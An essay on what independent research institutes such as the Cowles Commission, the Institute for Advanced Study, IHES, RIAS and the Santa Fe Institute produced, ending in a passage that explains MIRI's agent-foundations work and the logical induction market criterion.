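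The Commission's theory came partly from outside, since Haavelmo wrote the first version of his main work before he joined. He wrote it in 1941 on a Rockefeller fellowship, with a great deal of help from Abraham Wald, and distributed fewer than 100 copies. When Marschak read a revised version in 1943, Haavelmo was working for the Norwegian merchant fleet in New York. Marschak wanted to print it as a Commission monograph, and because that series was closed to outsiders, he made Haavelmo a research associate. Wartime paper rationing then ruled out a monograph, so the work appeared in July 1944 in *Econometrica*, which had spare paper because it had been skipping its July issues. Bjerkholt thinks Haavelmo was probably the only research associate whom the Commission never paid. Even when he spent 1946 in Chicago, his salary came from a project on agriculture.

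The central idea came from outside the Commission. Marschak recognised its importance when few others had read about it, got it published and assembled the people who turned it into usable methods.

### Staff and prizes

Nine future winners of the Nobel prize in economics worked for the Commission as staff or consultants during its Chicago years, according to *The Cowles Commission and the Emerging Chicago School* (Dimand and Rivot, 2020).

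| Laureate | Work connected with the Commission |
|---|---|
| Trygve Haavelmo | Probability as the basis of econometrics |
| Tjalling Koopmans | Estimating systems of equations; later "activity analysis", the mathematics of dividing resources among production processes |
| Lawrence Klein | Statistical models of the American economy |
| Leonid Hurwicz | Theory of estimation in systems of equations |
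| Kenneth Arrow | Proof that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions; with Debreu, proof that prices exist at which all markets balance |
| Gérard Debreu | The proof with Arrow |
| Harry Markowitz | Choosing investments by weighing risk against return |
| Herbert Simon | Contributions to the volumes Koopmans edited; early work on the limits of rational choice |
| Franco Modigliani | Consultant; had written his doctorate under Marschak in New York |

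The list has the same weakness as the count of Fields medallists at the Institute for Advanced Study, since Simon and Modigliani did most of their prizewinning work elsewhere. It also leaves out Wald. But Koopmans, Klein and Arrow published major work as Commission monographs, so the Commission's record doesn't depend on visitors.

The Commission's range of subjects also widened quickly. By June 1949, when it held a conference on activity analysis, its main interest had moved from statistics to pure theory. Düppe and Weintraub (2013), in *Siting the New Economic Science*, argue that it came to represent new technical standards behind most later advances in economic theory.

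### Which causes mattered?

The Cowles family gave the Commission about as much in the good years as in the lean ones, so money was not what changed in 1943. The Commission ran on $27,000 in 1939. In December 1944 Cowles told the University he was confident of raising $20,000 a year for the next five years, and in 1947 he increased the figure to $25,000. Rockefeller grants and university salaries came on top of this and paid for some of the new staff. Cowles mattered because he kept paying through a decade of thin results. He had started out wanting to understand the stock market, but he doesn't seem to have minded that his researchers were working on something else.

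*Econometrica* was already ten years old in 1943. Haavelmo could publish there work that a general economics journal might not have accepted, but having the journal had not been enough for the Commission to produce a lasting theory during its Colorado years. The Commission had also had university ties since 1939, and these weren't enough during three years under Yntema, although the war makes those years a poor test.

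Marschak brought in people and gave them a shared problem. The war and the persecution of Jews had brought an unusual number of able Europeans to America, some of them desperate for work. In 1939 the University of Chicago could have hired Wald, who was living on a Commission stipend of $1,000 a year, but its mathematicians weren't interested. Hurwicz, who reached the United States in 1940, received only one job offer. Like the immigrants at the Rockefeller Institute, these recruits owed little to the local profession, and they already knew one another's work through the Econometric Society. A new institute can't count on finding people like this for so little money.

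Luck played a part too. Haavelmo had almost given up hope of his fellowship when it came through in November 1939. Bjerkholt points out that without it, he would have been back in Norway before the German invasion, and economists might never have heard of him.

Frisch had described much of the shared problem in 1937, when the Commission had nobody to work on it. By early 1946 Marschak had a core group of eight. They usually met twice a week to discuss one or two papers, rarely with more than ten people present. During a speaker's opening presentation, the others could interrupt only to ask clarifying questions. The staff took minutes and circulated some of them to collaborators elsewhere.

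The group could work very quickly. On Christmas Eve 1945 Abraham Girshick, a statistician at the Department of Agriculture, wrote to Marschak with a simpler way of estimating the equations in a small system. Koopmans and Rubin had analysed it by 10 January. Theodore Anderson, who had joined in November, then generalised it with Rubin, and the whole group discussed the result on 8 and 15 February. This became limited information maximum likelihood, which estimates one equation without requiring the economist to specify all the others in full. Anderson had already developed the necessary algebra for a different problem in his dissertation. The episode supports Hollingsworth's emphasis on constant conversation between specialities, in this case among theorists.

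University posts helped the Commission recruit and keep people, though it could still lose candidates to a bigger university. Marschak told the University in 1945 that short contracts could hardly attract mature researchers and wasted money on training apprentices who soon left. In 1943, when he tried to recruit Wald, who was by then at Columbia University, the Commission could offer $3,500 a year, and Wald replied that he could not consider it without a faculty position. Marschak persuaded the University to create one, but Wald turned it down when Columbia promoted him. In 1945 he turned down a full professorship at $8,000 for the same reason.

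### The quarrel with Chicago's economists

Milton Friedman joined the economics department in 1946 and became the Commission's sharpest critic. He distrusted attempts to model the whole economy at once, and suspected that mathematicians who entered economics were too inclined to favour central planning. Marschak, Klein and others wanted their models to help governments manage employment and demand. The two camps also fought over appointments. Koopmans made things worse in 1947 with "Measurement Without Theory", which attacked a statistical study of business cycles by two of Friedman's former teachers. He argued that they had collected facts without a theory to interpret them.

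In the Commission's seminars, Friedman kept suggesting that its estimates merely reflected the prejudices of whoever made them. "But what if the investigator is honest?" Koopmans once exclaimed. An honest investigator may still have the wrong theory, and the assumptions that identify an equation come from theory. Friedman also asked how to choose among the many models that fit the same period. Marschak, the Commission's director, answered that more data would eventually reveal the true one. This was a weak reply, because the Commission itself had shown why more data sometimes cannot help, as with the two demand curves above.

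The Rockefeller Foundation asked Friedman for his opinion of the Commission's approach. Dimand and Rivot quote his memorandum, which the Foundation filed in 1948. Friedman thought the experiment would fail, largely because the staff were mathematicians and statisticians with no experience of careful empirical work on a small part of the economy. But he wanted it to get a fair trial, because in uncharted fields a few successes make up for many failures. He suggested that the Foundation press the Commission to explain its work in ordinary language and to specify in advance what would count as failure. Any institute that depends on donations could use the second suggestion.

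The Commission tested its own work. Carl Christ, a staff member, revised Klein's model and compared its predictions for 1948 with naïve rules, such as assuming that next year will be like this one. The model did worse than the naïve rule on about half the variables, and its average error was, if anything, larger. Friedman congratulated the Commission on its objectivity and declared Klein's experiment unsuccessful. The result was embarrassing because the Commission's founder had begun by showing that forecasters did no better than chance, though a single year is a very small test.

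Histories often present the move to Yale as the outcome of this quarrel. *The Cowles Commission and Foundation for Research in Economics* (Dimand, 2019), for example, attributes it to methodological, ideological and personal conflict. *Cowles Commission. Arrow declines offer for joint appointment of research director*, on Economics in the Rear-view Mirror, reproduces letters from 1953 that suggest a less simple explanation. Koopmans wanted to step down as director, and the Commission and the University jointly offered Arrow the post with a tenured chair at $12,000 a year. The economics department supported the offer unanimously, and its chairman, Theodore Schultz, called such agreement rare. Arrow declined because he did not want to be an administrator.

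The Commission then approached James Tobin of Yale. Tobin asked Schultz whether the department would have wanted him without the Commission, and Schultz said no. When Tobin telephoned Koopmans to decline, Koopmans asked whether Yale might like to have him for his sabbatical year. During that year they arranged for the whole Commission to move, and in 1955 it became the Cowles Foundation at Yale. The department's selective hostility clearly contributed to the move, but the immediate problem, as in Colorado Springs, was that the Commission could not find a director.

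### Did the theory last?

The identification results easily pass the test of precision. They specify exactly which assumptions allow an economist to recover which equation, and others can check the proofs. They also belong to a theory built in levels, as Rice and Manheim ask. Haavelmo's account of probability supported the conditions for identification, which in turn supported methods of estimation and models of whole economies.

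The best evidence that outsiders used the Commission's theory comes from the Commission's opponents. Robert Lucas and other intellectual heirs of Friedman shared his doubts about government management of the economy, but they built "dynamic stochastic general equilibrium" models, which are mathematical models of the whole economy with random shocks. Dimand and Rivot remark that every part of that name would have pleased Koopmans and appalled Friedman.

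The theory has outlived Marschak's econometric team, though not the Commission itself, which still exists under another name. The team broke up in the late 1940s and both Marschak and Koopmans moved on to other subjects, but economists elsewhere continued the work. Dimand notes that Cowles became less distinct from the rest of economics as formal methods spread through the discipline. In the sociologists' model, this is how a successful group ends.

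The large statistical models built on the theory have held up less well. Lucas argued in the 1970s that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so equations fitted under one policy may fail under another. In Frisch's terms, these equations were not structural. In 1980 Christopher Sims proposed models with far fewer theoretical assumptions, which revived part of the approach Koopmans had attacked in 1947. Both objections concern the assumptions economists used to identify their equations, but neither shows that economists could have done without such assumptions. To predict the effect of a new tax, an economist still needs assumptions that distinguish supply from demand.

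### How independent was it?

The Commission was most independent in Colorado, where it did its least important work. In its best years it remained a separate corporation but depended on the University. University officials chose Marschak with little involvement from Cowles, who happened to agree. From 1943 the University appointed the Commission's advisory committee, replacing a council that the Econometric Society had nominated. The Commission had to apply for Rockefeller money through a university committee, and only the University could offer tenure.

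Marschak did keep control of research appointments. In December 1945 he wrote to the University's president that waiting for the economics department to approve each appointment would "utterly paralyze the administration of research". He argued that departments need good teachers and a balance of subjects, while a research group needs specialists, and that economists left to themselves would hire fewer mathematicians. He was also largely free to choose the Commission's problems, apart from a wartime study of price controls that he inherited and handed to someone else as soon as he could.

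The family's money was less secure than it looked. Cowles would not make his 1944 pledge legally binding, and most of the donations came from relatives, for whom he could not make commitments. Marschak worried that the Commission would not outlive Cowles, and arguments over funding took up much of his energy before he gave up the directorship in 1948. The funding was not settled until 1955, when Yale insisted that Cowles provide an endowment. Haavelmo's work had by then been in print for eleven years.

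## What happened at other independent institutes?

The Cowles Commission worked for 23 years before it had an endowment. The Institute for Advanced Study had one from the start but still gave up one of its most productive lines of research.

### The Institute for Advanced Study

Louis Bamberger, a department-store owner from Newark, and his sister Caroline Fuld founded the Institute for Advanced Study in 1930. *An early history of computing at Princeton* (Edwards, 2012) reports that Bamberger had taken his money out of the stock market just before the 1929 crash. The first director was Abraham Flexner, whose brother Simon ran the Rockefeller Institute. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Institute for Advanced Study (Princeton, N.J.)*, the founding principles were to choose people on ability alone and let them follow their curiosity, with no fixed goals and no concern for immediate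 usefulness.

The mathematician Oswald Veblen gave up a chair at Princeton University in 1932 to become the first professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, which he saw partly as a refuge for European scientists. Albert Einstein, Hermann Weyl and John von Neumann soon joined him. The Institute shared a building with the University's mathematicians until 1939, so its professors could work alongside a full department without having to teach. By 1957 it had an endowment of about $18 million, and The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute* counted about 75 visiting members in mathematics and 25 in history.

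Much of the Institute's work was pure mathematics, but its most widely used result is a computer design. Engineers had to rewire ENIAC, the University of Pennsylvania's wartime computer, for each new problem. Von Neumann's design stored instructions as numbers, in the same memory as the data. Suppose 7 is the code for "add" and the instruction 7100 means "add the number in place 100 to the running total". To add up the 500 numbers in places 100 to 599, the machine carries out this instruction and then adds 1 to it, making it 7101. Another instruction makes the machine repeat these steps until it has added the number in place 599. A handful of instructions can therefore replace 500. Storing instructions as numbers also allows one program to write or alter another, as software developers' tools routinely do.

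The Institute deserves only part of the credit. Turing had described a universal machine in 1936, and von Neumann set out much of the design in a June 1945 report on a planned successor to ENIAC. Willis Ware, one of the Institute's engineers, doubted that anyone would ever settle who originated the ideas. The Institute contributed a detailed logical design, which von Neumann, Arthur Burks and Herman Goldstine wrote in 1946, and a working machine that other people could copy.

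Von Neumann thought an independent scientific body was the right place to build his computer. He argued, as Dyson quotes him in *An Artificially Created Universe*, that government laboratories were building devices for specialised purposes and that a company's own past procedures would keep it from making "as fresh a start". But when he proposed the project, the Institute did not accept applied mathematics, let alone engineering, and the computer would triple the School of Mathematics' budget. The director, Frank Aydelotte, supported it anyway because he would do almost anything to keep von Neumann.

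A dozen engineers built the machine for less than $1 million. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Navy and the Army paid most of the cost, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*. The machine was doing calculations by the summer of 1951, and by March 1953 other laboratories had completed eight copies.

In the summer of 1957 the Institute handed the computer over to Princeton University. According to The Harvard Crimson, the Institute considered designing the machine to be advanced study, but not running it. Researchers at various companies were already improving on the original, and the Institute didn't want to maintain an old machine as a laboratory instrument. The project had also lost its main champion when von Neumann died that February. Jule Charney, who directed the Institute's work on weather theory, had left the year before.

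The decision was defensible as far as the machine was concerned, but it took the Institute out of computing just as computer science was becoming a field. It resembled Simon Flexner's policy of closing a laboratory when its head left. Computer science suffered little because the machine's design had already spread. The loss was mostly the Institute's, though nobody can say what its computing group would have achieved without von Neumann.

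### The Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques

The Princeton institute was the model for the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), which Léon Motchane founded near Paris in 1958. Motchane, a Russian-born businessman who had taken a doctorate in mathematics in his fifties, raised the first money from French companies. In its first dozen years, IHES had only about half a dozen permanent professors.

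Alexander Grothendieck, one of the first two professors at IHES, was 30 when Motchane founded the institute and already had an international reputation. He was stateless, so he could not hold most permanent posts at French universities. At IHES he rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, with help from his fellow founding professor, Jean Dieudonné, and from a seminar that drew mathematicians from all over Paris.

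Grothendieck's basic object was the scheme. The older approach described a shape by its points, which loses information. For example, the parabola $y=x^2$ crosses the line $y=\tfrac14$ twice, at $x=\tfrac12$ and $x=-\tfrac12$. As the line moves down to $y=0$, the two crossings merge into one point. A list of points would show a single crossing, the same as if two straight lines had met there. A scheme also includes the polynomials on the shape. At the merged point, $x^2=0$, so every polynomial in $x$ reduces to the form $a+bx$. Specifying one takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, whereas an ordinary crossing needs only one, so the scheme still shows that two points merged.

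Schemes also work in number systems where there is no picture to draw, and this let Grothendieck attack a famous problem. In 1949 André Weil had conjectured that the number of solutions of an equation in a finite number system depends on the shape that the equation defines over the complex numbers. Take $y^2=x^3+x$ in arithmetic modulo 5, where the only numbers are 0 to 4 and counting wraps around. The solutions are $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and by convention one more "at infinity", which makes 4. There are also larger systems that contain this one, with $5^n$ elements for each $n$. The number of solutions in them is

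$$N_n = 5^n+1-(1+2i)^n-(1-2i)^n,$$

where $i$ is the square root of −1. This gives 4 for $n=1$, 32 for $n=2$ and 148 for $n=3$. Two complex numbers appear in the formula because the complex solutions of the equation form the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops: one around the hole and one through it. Both numbers have size $\sqrt5$, so the count can never be far from $5^n+1$.

Mathematicians had already proved this for curves, but Weil conjectured it for shapes of every dimension. The difficulty was that a finite set of solutions has no loops to count. Grothendieck, Michael Artin and others built a substitute for counting loops that works for schemes over any number system, and used it to prove much of what Weil had conjectured. In 1973, Pierre Deligne, a student of Grothendieck's who had become a professor at IHES, proved the last and hardest part, which concerned the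 size of the numbers in the formula.

By then Grothendieck had left. He resigned in 1970, aged 42, after learning that a small part of the institute's budget came from the Ministry of Defence. Only four of the thirteen chapters he had planned for his main treatise appeared. The theory survived because hundreds of other people could already use it. Andrew Wiles relied on it in the 1990s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a 350-year-old problem unrelated to Grothendieck's reasons for developing schemes. IHES survived too, with the French state as a major funder.

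### The Research Institute for Advanced Studies

The Research Institute for Advanced Studies (RIAS) in Baltimore is a borderline case because a company owned it. George Bunker, who ran the aircraft manufacturer Glenn L. Martin Company, founded it in 1955 because he believed that progress in aerospace would depend on well-supported mathematics. Harold Kushner, who worked at RIAS, recalled in a 2015 essay for Brown University that government agencies funded its mathematics and that it was "virtually completely independent". He compared it to a very good, free-wheeling academic department with many visitors. Company ownership meant that RIAS was not legally independent, but it was largely free to choose its problems. It was only partly independent financially, because the agencies paid for the research but the company could still end it.

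The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 persuaded Solomon Lefschetz to come out of retirement at 73 and lead the mathematicians at RIAS. Lefschetz had trained as an engineer, but turned to mathematics after losing both hands in an explosion at Westinghouse, and later chaired Princeton's mathematics department for many years. At RIAS he gathered specialists in dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change over time. Rudolf Kalman led a second group on control under random disturbances. Kushner thought RIAS probably had the world's largest concentration of researchers in these areas.

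Kalman's best-known result is a method for getting accurate information out of inaccurate measurements as they arrive. Austin, in *The Kalman Filter*, introduces it with a single unknown number, the weight of an object on an unreliable scale. Suppose the current estimate is $x$ with variance $P$, and the scale gives a new reading $z$ with variance $R$. The filter computes

$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad x_{\text{new}}=x+K(z-x),\qquad P_{\text{new}}=(1-K)P.$$

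$K$, the "gain", is the fraction of the way that the estimate moves towards the new reading. It is close to 1 when the old estimate is much less certain than the scale, and close to 0 when the scale is much less certain than the estimate. Austin's scale has a standard deviation of 2 grams, so $R=4$. Starting from the first reading, the first four give:

| Reading (g) | Gain | Estimate (g) | Variance |
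|---|---|---|---|
| 50.4 | – | 50.4 | 4 |
| 46.0 | 1/2 | 48.2 | 2 |
| 46.1 | 1/3 | 47.5 | 1.33 |
| 45.1 | 1/4 | 46.9 | 1 |

So far the filter has only computed a running average, but it does more when the quantity itself changes. Suppose the object is a potted plant that starts to gain and lose water after the second reading, so its weight drifts at random with a variance of 2 between weighings. The variance of the estimate is 2 just after the second reading and rises to 4 by the third. The gain is then 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the estimate moves from 48.2 to 47.15. The new variance is 2 again, so the gain will stay at 1/2 for every later reading. In a plain average, the hundredth reading would count for only 1% of the estimate, even if the plant had lost half its water by then.

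A spacecraft also moves in ways that the laws of motion partly predict. The filter moves the old estimate to where the craft should now be, increases the variance to allow for disturbances, then corrects the estimate with the new measurement. Tracking both position and velocity takes a list of numbers instead of one, and a matrix instead of a variance, but the steps are the same. If the system is linear and the errors are normally distributed, no other method has a smaller expected squared error on the same measurements.

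The filter also suited the computers of the time. Cipra points out that the millionth update takes no more work than the first, because the filter needs only the latest estimate and its variance, not the earlier readings. Engineers had been using a method that Norbert Wiener developed at MIT in the 1940s, but it worked only for systems whose dynamics stayed constant, which ruled out much of what missile and space engineers wanted to do. Austin adds that the algorithm seems to have appeared earlier in other forms, but engineers learned it from Kalman's paper.

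They did not learn it at once. Kalman published in a mechanical engineering journal in 1960, and Richard Bucy, his co-author on a second paper in 1961, recalled that "no one was very interested in the papers originally". SpaceRef's *Stanley Schmidt Former NASA Ames Aerospace Engineer Dies* (2015) reports that other electrical engineers had rejected Kalman's work. Stanley Schmidt, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, was trying to work out how a crew could navigate to the Moon and back. When Kalman gave a talk there, Schmidt saw that the filter could solve the problem. (NASA's account, based on the memories of Schmidt's son, is that Schmidt invited Kalman. SpaceRef has Kalman inviting himself.)

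Kalman's theory was linear, so Schmidt had to extend it to handle the nonlinear flight of a spacecraft. By the following summer his team had a practical version, and *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position* (Smith, Schmidt and McGee, 1962) applied it to a vehicle flying round the Moon. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) calls the Ames work the first publicly known application. The computer that guided Apollo 11's lunar module to the surface ran a Kalman filter, as did the ground stations that tracked it. William Lear, the engineer who wrote the ground stations' program, recalled finishing the last check the day before launch. Airliners, air traffic control and laptop trackpads have since used the filter. It still has trouble with strongly nonlinear problems, and Bucy thought people sometimes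 overused it.

RIAS had produced a precise result with important outside users within about six years of opening. Then in 1964 the Martin Company's goals shifted and the group broke up. The largest number went to Brown University, where they founded a centre for dynamical systems that now bears Lefschetz's name. Kalman went to Stanford. RIAS carried on in name until 1973, when the company renamed it Martin Marietta Laboratories and turned it away from basic research. The institute's decline did not harm the theory, because NASA was already using the filter by 1964. The group also did well at Brown, where Kushner reports that the centre kept growing, with graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and permanent appointments.

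### The Santa Fe Institute

George Cowan, a chemist who had directed research at Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded the Santa Fe Institute in 1984 with colleagues, most of them also from Los Alamos. They wanted to study what economies, ecosystems and other systems of many interacting parts have in common. Its money came from federal grants, foundations and companies, including the bank Citicorp, which paid for early work on economics. Few scientists are based there permanently. Most members have a job at a university and visit, so the institute can cover many subjects with a small payroll.

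Its best-known theory concerns how much energy animals use. Max Kleiber observed in the 1930s that energy use rises roughly as the ¾ power of body weight, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and two ecologists, James Brown and Brian Enquist, proposed that the exponent comes from the geometry of blood vessels.

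Suppose each vessel splits into two, and the smallest vessels, the capillaries, are the same size in every species. The two branches together have the same cross-section as their parent. Each branch supplies half of the parent's volume of tissue, so it is shorter by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26. An animal with twice as many capillaries needs one more level of branching, and its main vessel must have twice the cross-section and 1.26 times the length, so it has about 2.52 times the volume. In a large animal the big vessels hold most of the blood, so the total amount of blood also rises by a factor of about 2.52. Blood makes up a roughly constant share of body weight, so the animal is about 2.52 times as heavy but has only twice as many capillaries to deliver oxygen. Since $2.52^{3/4}=2$, the number of capillaries grows as the 3/4 power of body weight.

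Ecologists had good reason to build on this theory. It uses a few assumptions about the vessels that carry resources through an organism to derive an exponent that had puzzled biologists for sixty years, and the same argument suggests how growth rates and lifespans should depend on weight. But later analyses found exponents closer to ⅔ in some groups of animals, and others found that no single exponent fits all mammals. The theory is precise and has many outside users, but its central prediction may be wrong.

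The Santa Fe Institute reports Hollingsworth's opinion that the institute produces a high percentage of breakthroughs for its size. The institute has an obvious interest in repeating this claim, which includes no count of the breakthroughs.

### Two institutes that lost their independence or closed

Jeff Hawkins, inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in Menlo Park, California, in 2002 to develop theories of how the cortex works. Hawkins funded its small group of theorists. In 2005 the institute moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and became the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, led by Bruno Olshausen, one of its researchers. Hawkins started a company, Numenta, to pursue his own ideas.

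No major theorem or method dates from those three years, but that is too short a time to judge an institute by its results. The research programme survived the move, and the group gained access to Berkeley's students. But it lost the freedom to make permanent appointments without a department's agreement, a freedom Marschak had defended at Chicago.

Gerald Edelman's Neurosciences Institute lasted much longer. Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for work on antibodies, founded the institute at Rockefeller University in 1981. In 1993 he moved it to California, where it occupied a purpose-built campus in La Jolla. He compared the institute to a monastery, and private donors paid for much of it.

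The institute's central theory was Edelman's own "Neural Darwinism", which holds that the brain starts with many varied groups of neurons and that experience strengthens the useful ones, much as natural selection favours some animals over others. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, attacked it in a 1989 article called "Neural Edelmanism", partly because groups of neurons don't reproduce. The theory was hard to test, and few outsiders based their work on it.

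Something more precise came out of the same institute in 1994. Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed to measure a brain's complexity by dividing it in two in every possible way and asking how much the state of one part reveals about the other. For each size of the smaller part they averaged this information, and then added up the averages. Take four neurons, each on or off with equal probability:

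- If all four are independent, no part reveals anything about the rest, and the complexity is 0.
- If all four always match, every split gives 1 bit. The average is 1 for parts of one neuron and 1 for parts of two, so the complexity is 2.
- If they form two matching pairs that are independent of each other, a single neuron shares 1 bit with the rest. A split into two halves gives 0 bits if it keeps both pairs together and 2 bits if it separates them. The three possible splits average 4/3, and the complexity is about 2.33.

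The measure was meant to give high scores to brains that are both specialised and integrated, but here it gives the highest score to a system whose halves have no connection. Tononi published a later theory of consciousness in 2004, after leaving for the University of Wisconsin. It uses the split where the least information crosses, so the two separate pairs score 0. Many neuroscientists reject the theory, but they argue about it in detail, which they rarely did with neural Darwinism. Sporns moved to Indiana University and became one of the founders of research on the brain as a network.

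The institute ran into financial trouble, gave up its campus in 2012 and moved to smaller premises. It effectively ended when Edelman died two years later. Some of its work survived at universities, where his younger colleagues had taken it.

### What the six cases have in common

| Institute | Founder and main money | People | Best-known theory | Outside users | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study | Bamberger and Fuld; endowment, with government money for the computer | About 100 members in 1957; many Europeans | Design of the stored-program computer | Eight laboratories by 1953, then the computer industry | Still independent; gave up its computer in 1957 |
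| IHES | Motchane; companies, later also the state | About six professors | Schemes | Number theorists and geometers | Still independent; Grothendieck left in 1970 |
| RIAS | Bunker's company; government agencies | Groups under Lefschetz and Kalman | Kalman filter | NASA, then most of aerospace | Group broke up in 1964, most going to Brown |
| Santa Fe Institute | Cowan and colleagues; grants, foundations, companies | Few residents, many visiting members | Blood-vessel model of energy use | Ecologists | Still independent |
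| Redwood Neuroscience Institute | Hawkins | A small group of theorists | None in three years | – | Joined Berkeley in 2005 |
| Neurosciences Institute | Edelman; largely private donors | Edelman and younger colleagues | Neural Darwinism; a measure of complexity | Few for the first, more for the second | Gave up its campus in 2012 |

The four institutes at the top of the table did their best-known work on problems that other people already had. Weil had published his conjectures nine years before IHES opened. Engineers knew that Wiener's filter could not handle systems whose dynamics changed, biologists knew Kleiber's exponent, and the physicists designing the hydrogen bomb wanted a faster computer. Outsiders could see the use of these institutes' new concepts without accepting a new goal, whereas Edelman asked them to accept a new picture of the whole brain.

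None of these institutes was isolated either. Two were next door to a university or within reach of several, and the Santa Fe Institute borrowed most of its scientists from universities. RIAS had no university nearby that worked in its field, so it relied on visitors and on Kalman's willingness to travel to people who might use his work. Without Schmidt, it might have been years before anyone applied the filter.

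All six also depended heavily on one or two people. Computing at Princeton barely outlasted von Neumann, the Neurosciences Institute barely outlasted Edelman, and nobody continued Grothendieck's treatise after he stopped working on it. A theory fared better than the project that produced it when an outsider had started using the theory while the founder was still at work. For example, Schmidt was using Kalman's filter within about a year of its publication.

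## What did MIRI's theory programme produce, and why did it end?

MIRI worked on foundational theory for eleven years, compared with nine at RIAS before its mathematicians left for Brown. It turned to full-time technical research in 2013 and produced its best-known result, logical induction, in 2016. In 2017 it moved most of its effort away from theory, and in 2024 it parted with its remaining theorists.

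MIRI's researchers studied agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how idealised agents should reason, decide, and trust themselves or their successors. They often started from AIXI, a definition of a perfect learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. It is also not part of the world it reasons about, so it cannot represent the possibility that somebody will unplug it. In 2015 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, set a target to "naturalise" AIXI by 2020, meaning to find an equally general theory for a reasoner that has limited computing power and is part of its own environment. MIRI itself called this target very ambitious. In autumn 2016 it had seven technical researchers and seven contractors.

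### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for limited computing power. It allows a perfect reasoner to be unsure how a coin will land, but not to be unsure of the result of a calculation, however long. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but this breaks the laws of probability, which require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, the basic facts of arithmetic imply that it is, so the statement must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the probability must be zero.

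Philosophers and statisticians had known about this problem since at least 1950. MIRI's researchers had written down two things a good reasoner should do about it. It should notice logical patterns, for example that a program cannot output both 3 and 4, and statistical ones, for example that the digits of π look random. They had simple algorithms for each, but these were incompatible. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who had joined MIRI within the previous year or so, found logical induction while trying to do both at once.

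### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat probabilities as prices. On each day $n$, the reasoner lists a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every statement $\phi$. Anyone may buy or sell shares in $\phi$ at that price, and each share is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process of deduction publishes proofs as the days pass. By day $n$, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

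A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and places orders. Let $T_i(\phi)$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that it buys on day $i$, with a negative number for sales. After $n$ days its gains and losses add up to

$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\phi}T_i(\phi)\,\big[W(\phi)-\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)\big],$$

where $W(\phi)$ is 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false. Since nobody knows yet which statements are true, $W$ can be any assignment of true and false that the published proofs have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if this total, over all days and all the assignments still possible on each day, has a floor but no ceiling. In other words, it can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, where "efficiently" means that the time a trader needs to work out its orders for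 day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, it fails the criterion. Suppose a trader buys one share a day and the proof appears on day 10. The trader's worst position is on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 10 every share is worth a dollar, so by day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead.

The criterion also constrains the prices of statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose deduction shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never show which. If they cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for five dollars, and at least ten of those shares must be worth a dollar each. A trader who could repeat this every day would have unlimited gains, so the two prices must eventually add up to at least a dollar.

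An efficient trader has time to calculate the $n$th digit of π by day $n$, so MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a plain-language account, uses digits at positions given by the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the fourth position already far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no trader can calculate these digits in time. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed near 15 cents. A trader could sell one share for each digit. If the digits behave as if they were random, about one in ten is a 7, so the trader collects 15 cents a share and pays out 10 on average. It has to let old bets settle before it makes many new ones, which limits its possible losses, but its gains can still grow without limit. If the price stayed near 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying instead, so only a price close to 10 cents leaves it nothing to exploit.

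Similar reasoning shows that prices rise before the proofs arrive. Suppose a series of theorems is quick to write down but takes 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on to prove. If the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the difference and start again. The price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ must therefore approach a dollar, however late its proof comes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before he could prove them.

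### How the algorithm works

If traders could use any strategy, a reasoner might be unable to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. One problem is the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy, but if the price is 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

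Finding prices for a single trader works in much the same way. For any continuous strategy, there are prices at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gains are therefore at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$ dollar.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm combines them into one. It gives each trader a budget and stops it from losing more than that. The $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars trades at a scale of $2^{-k-b}$, so the most that the whole combination can lose is

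$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$

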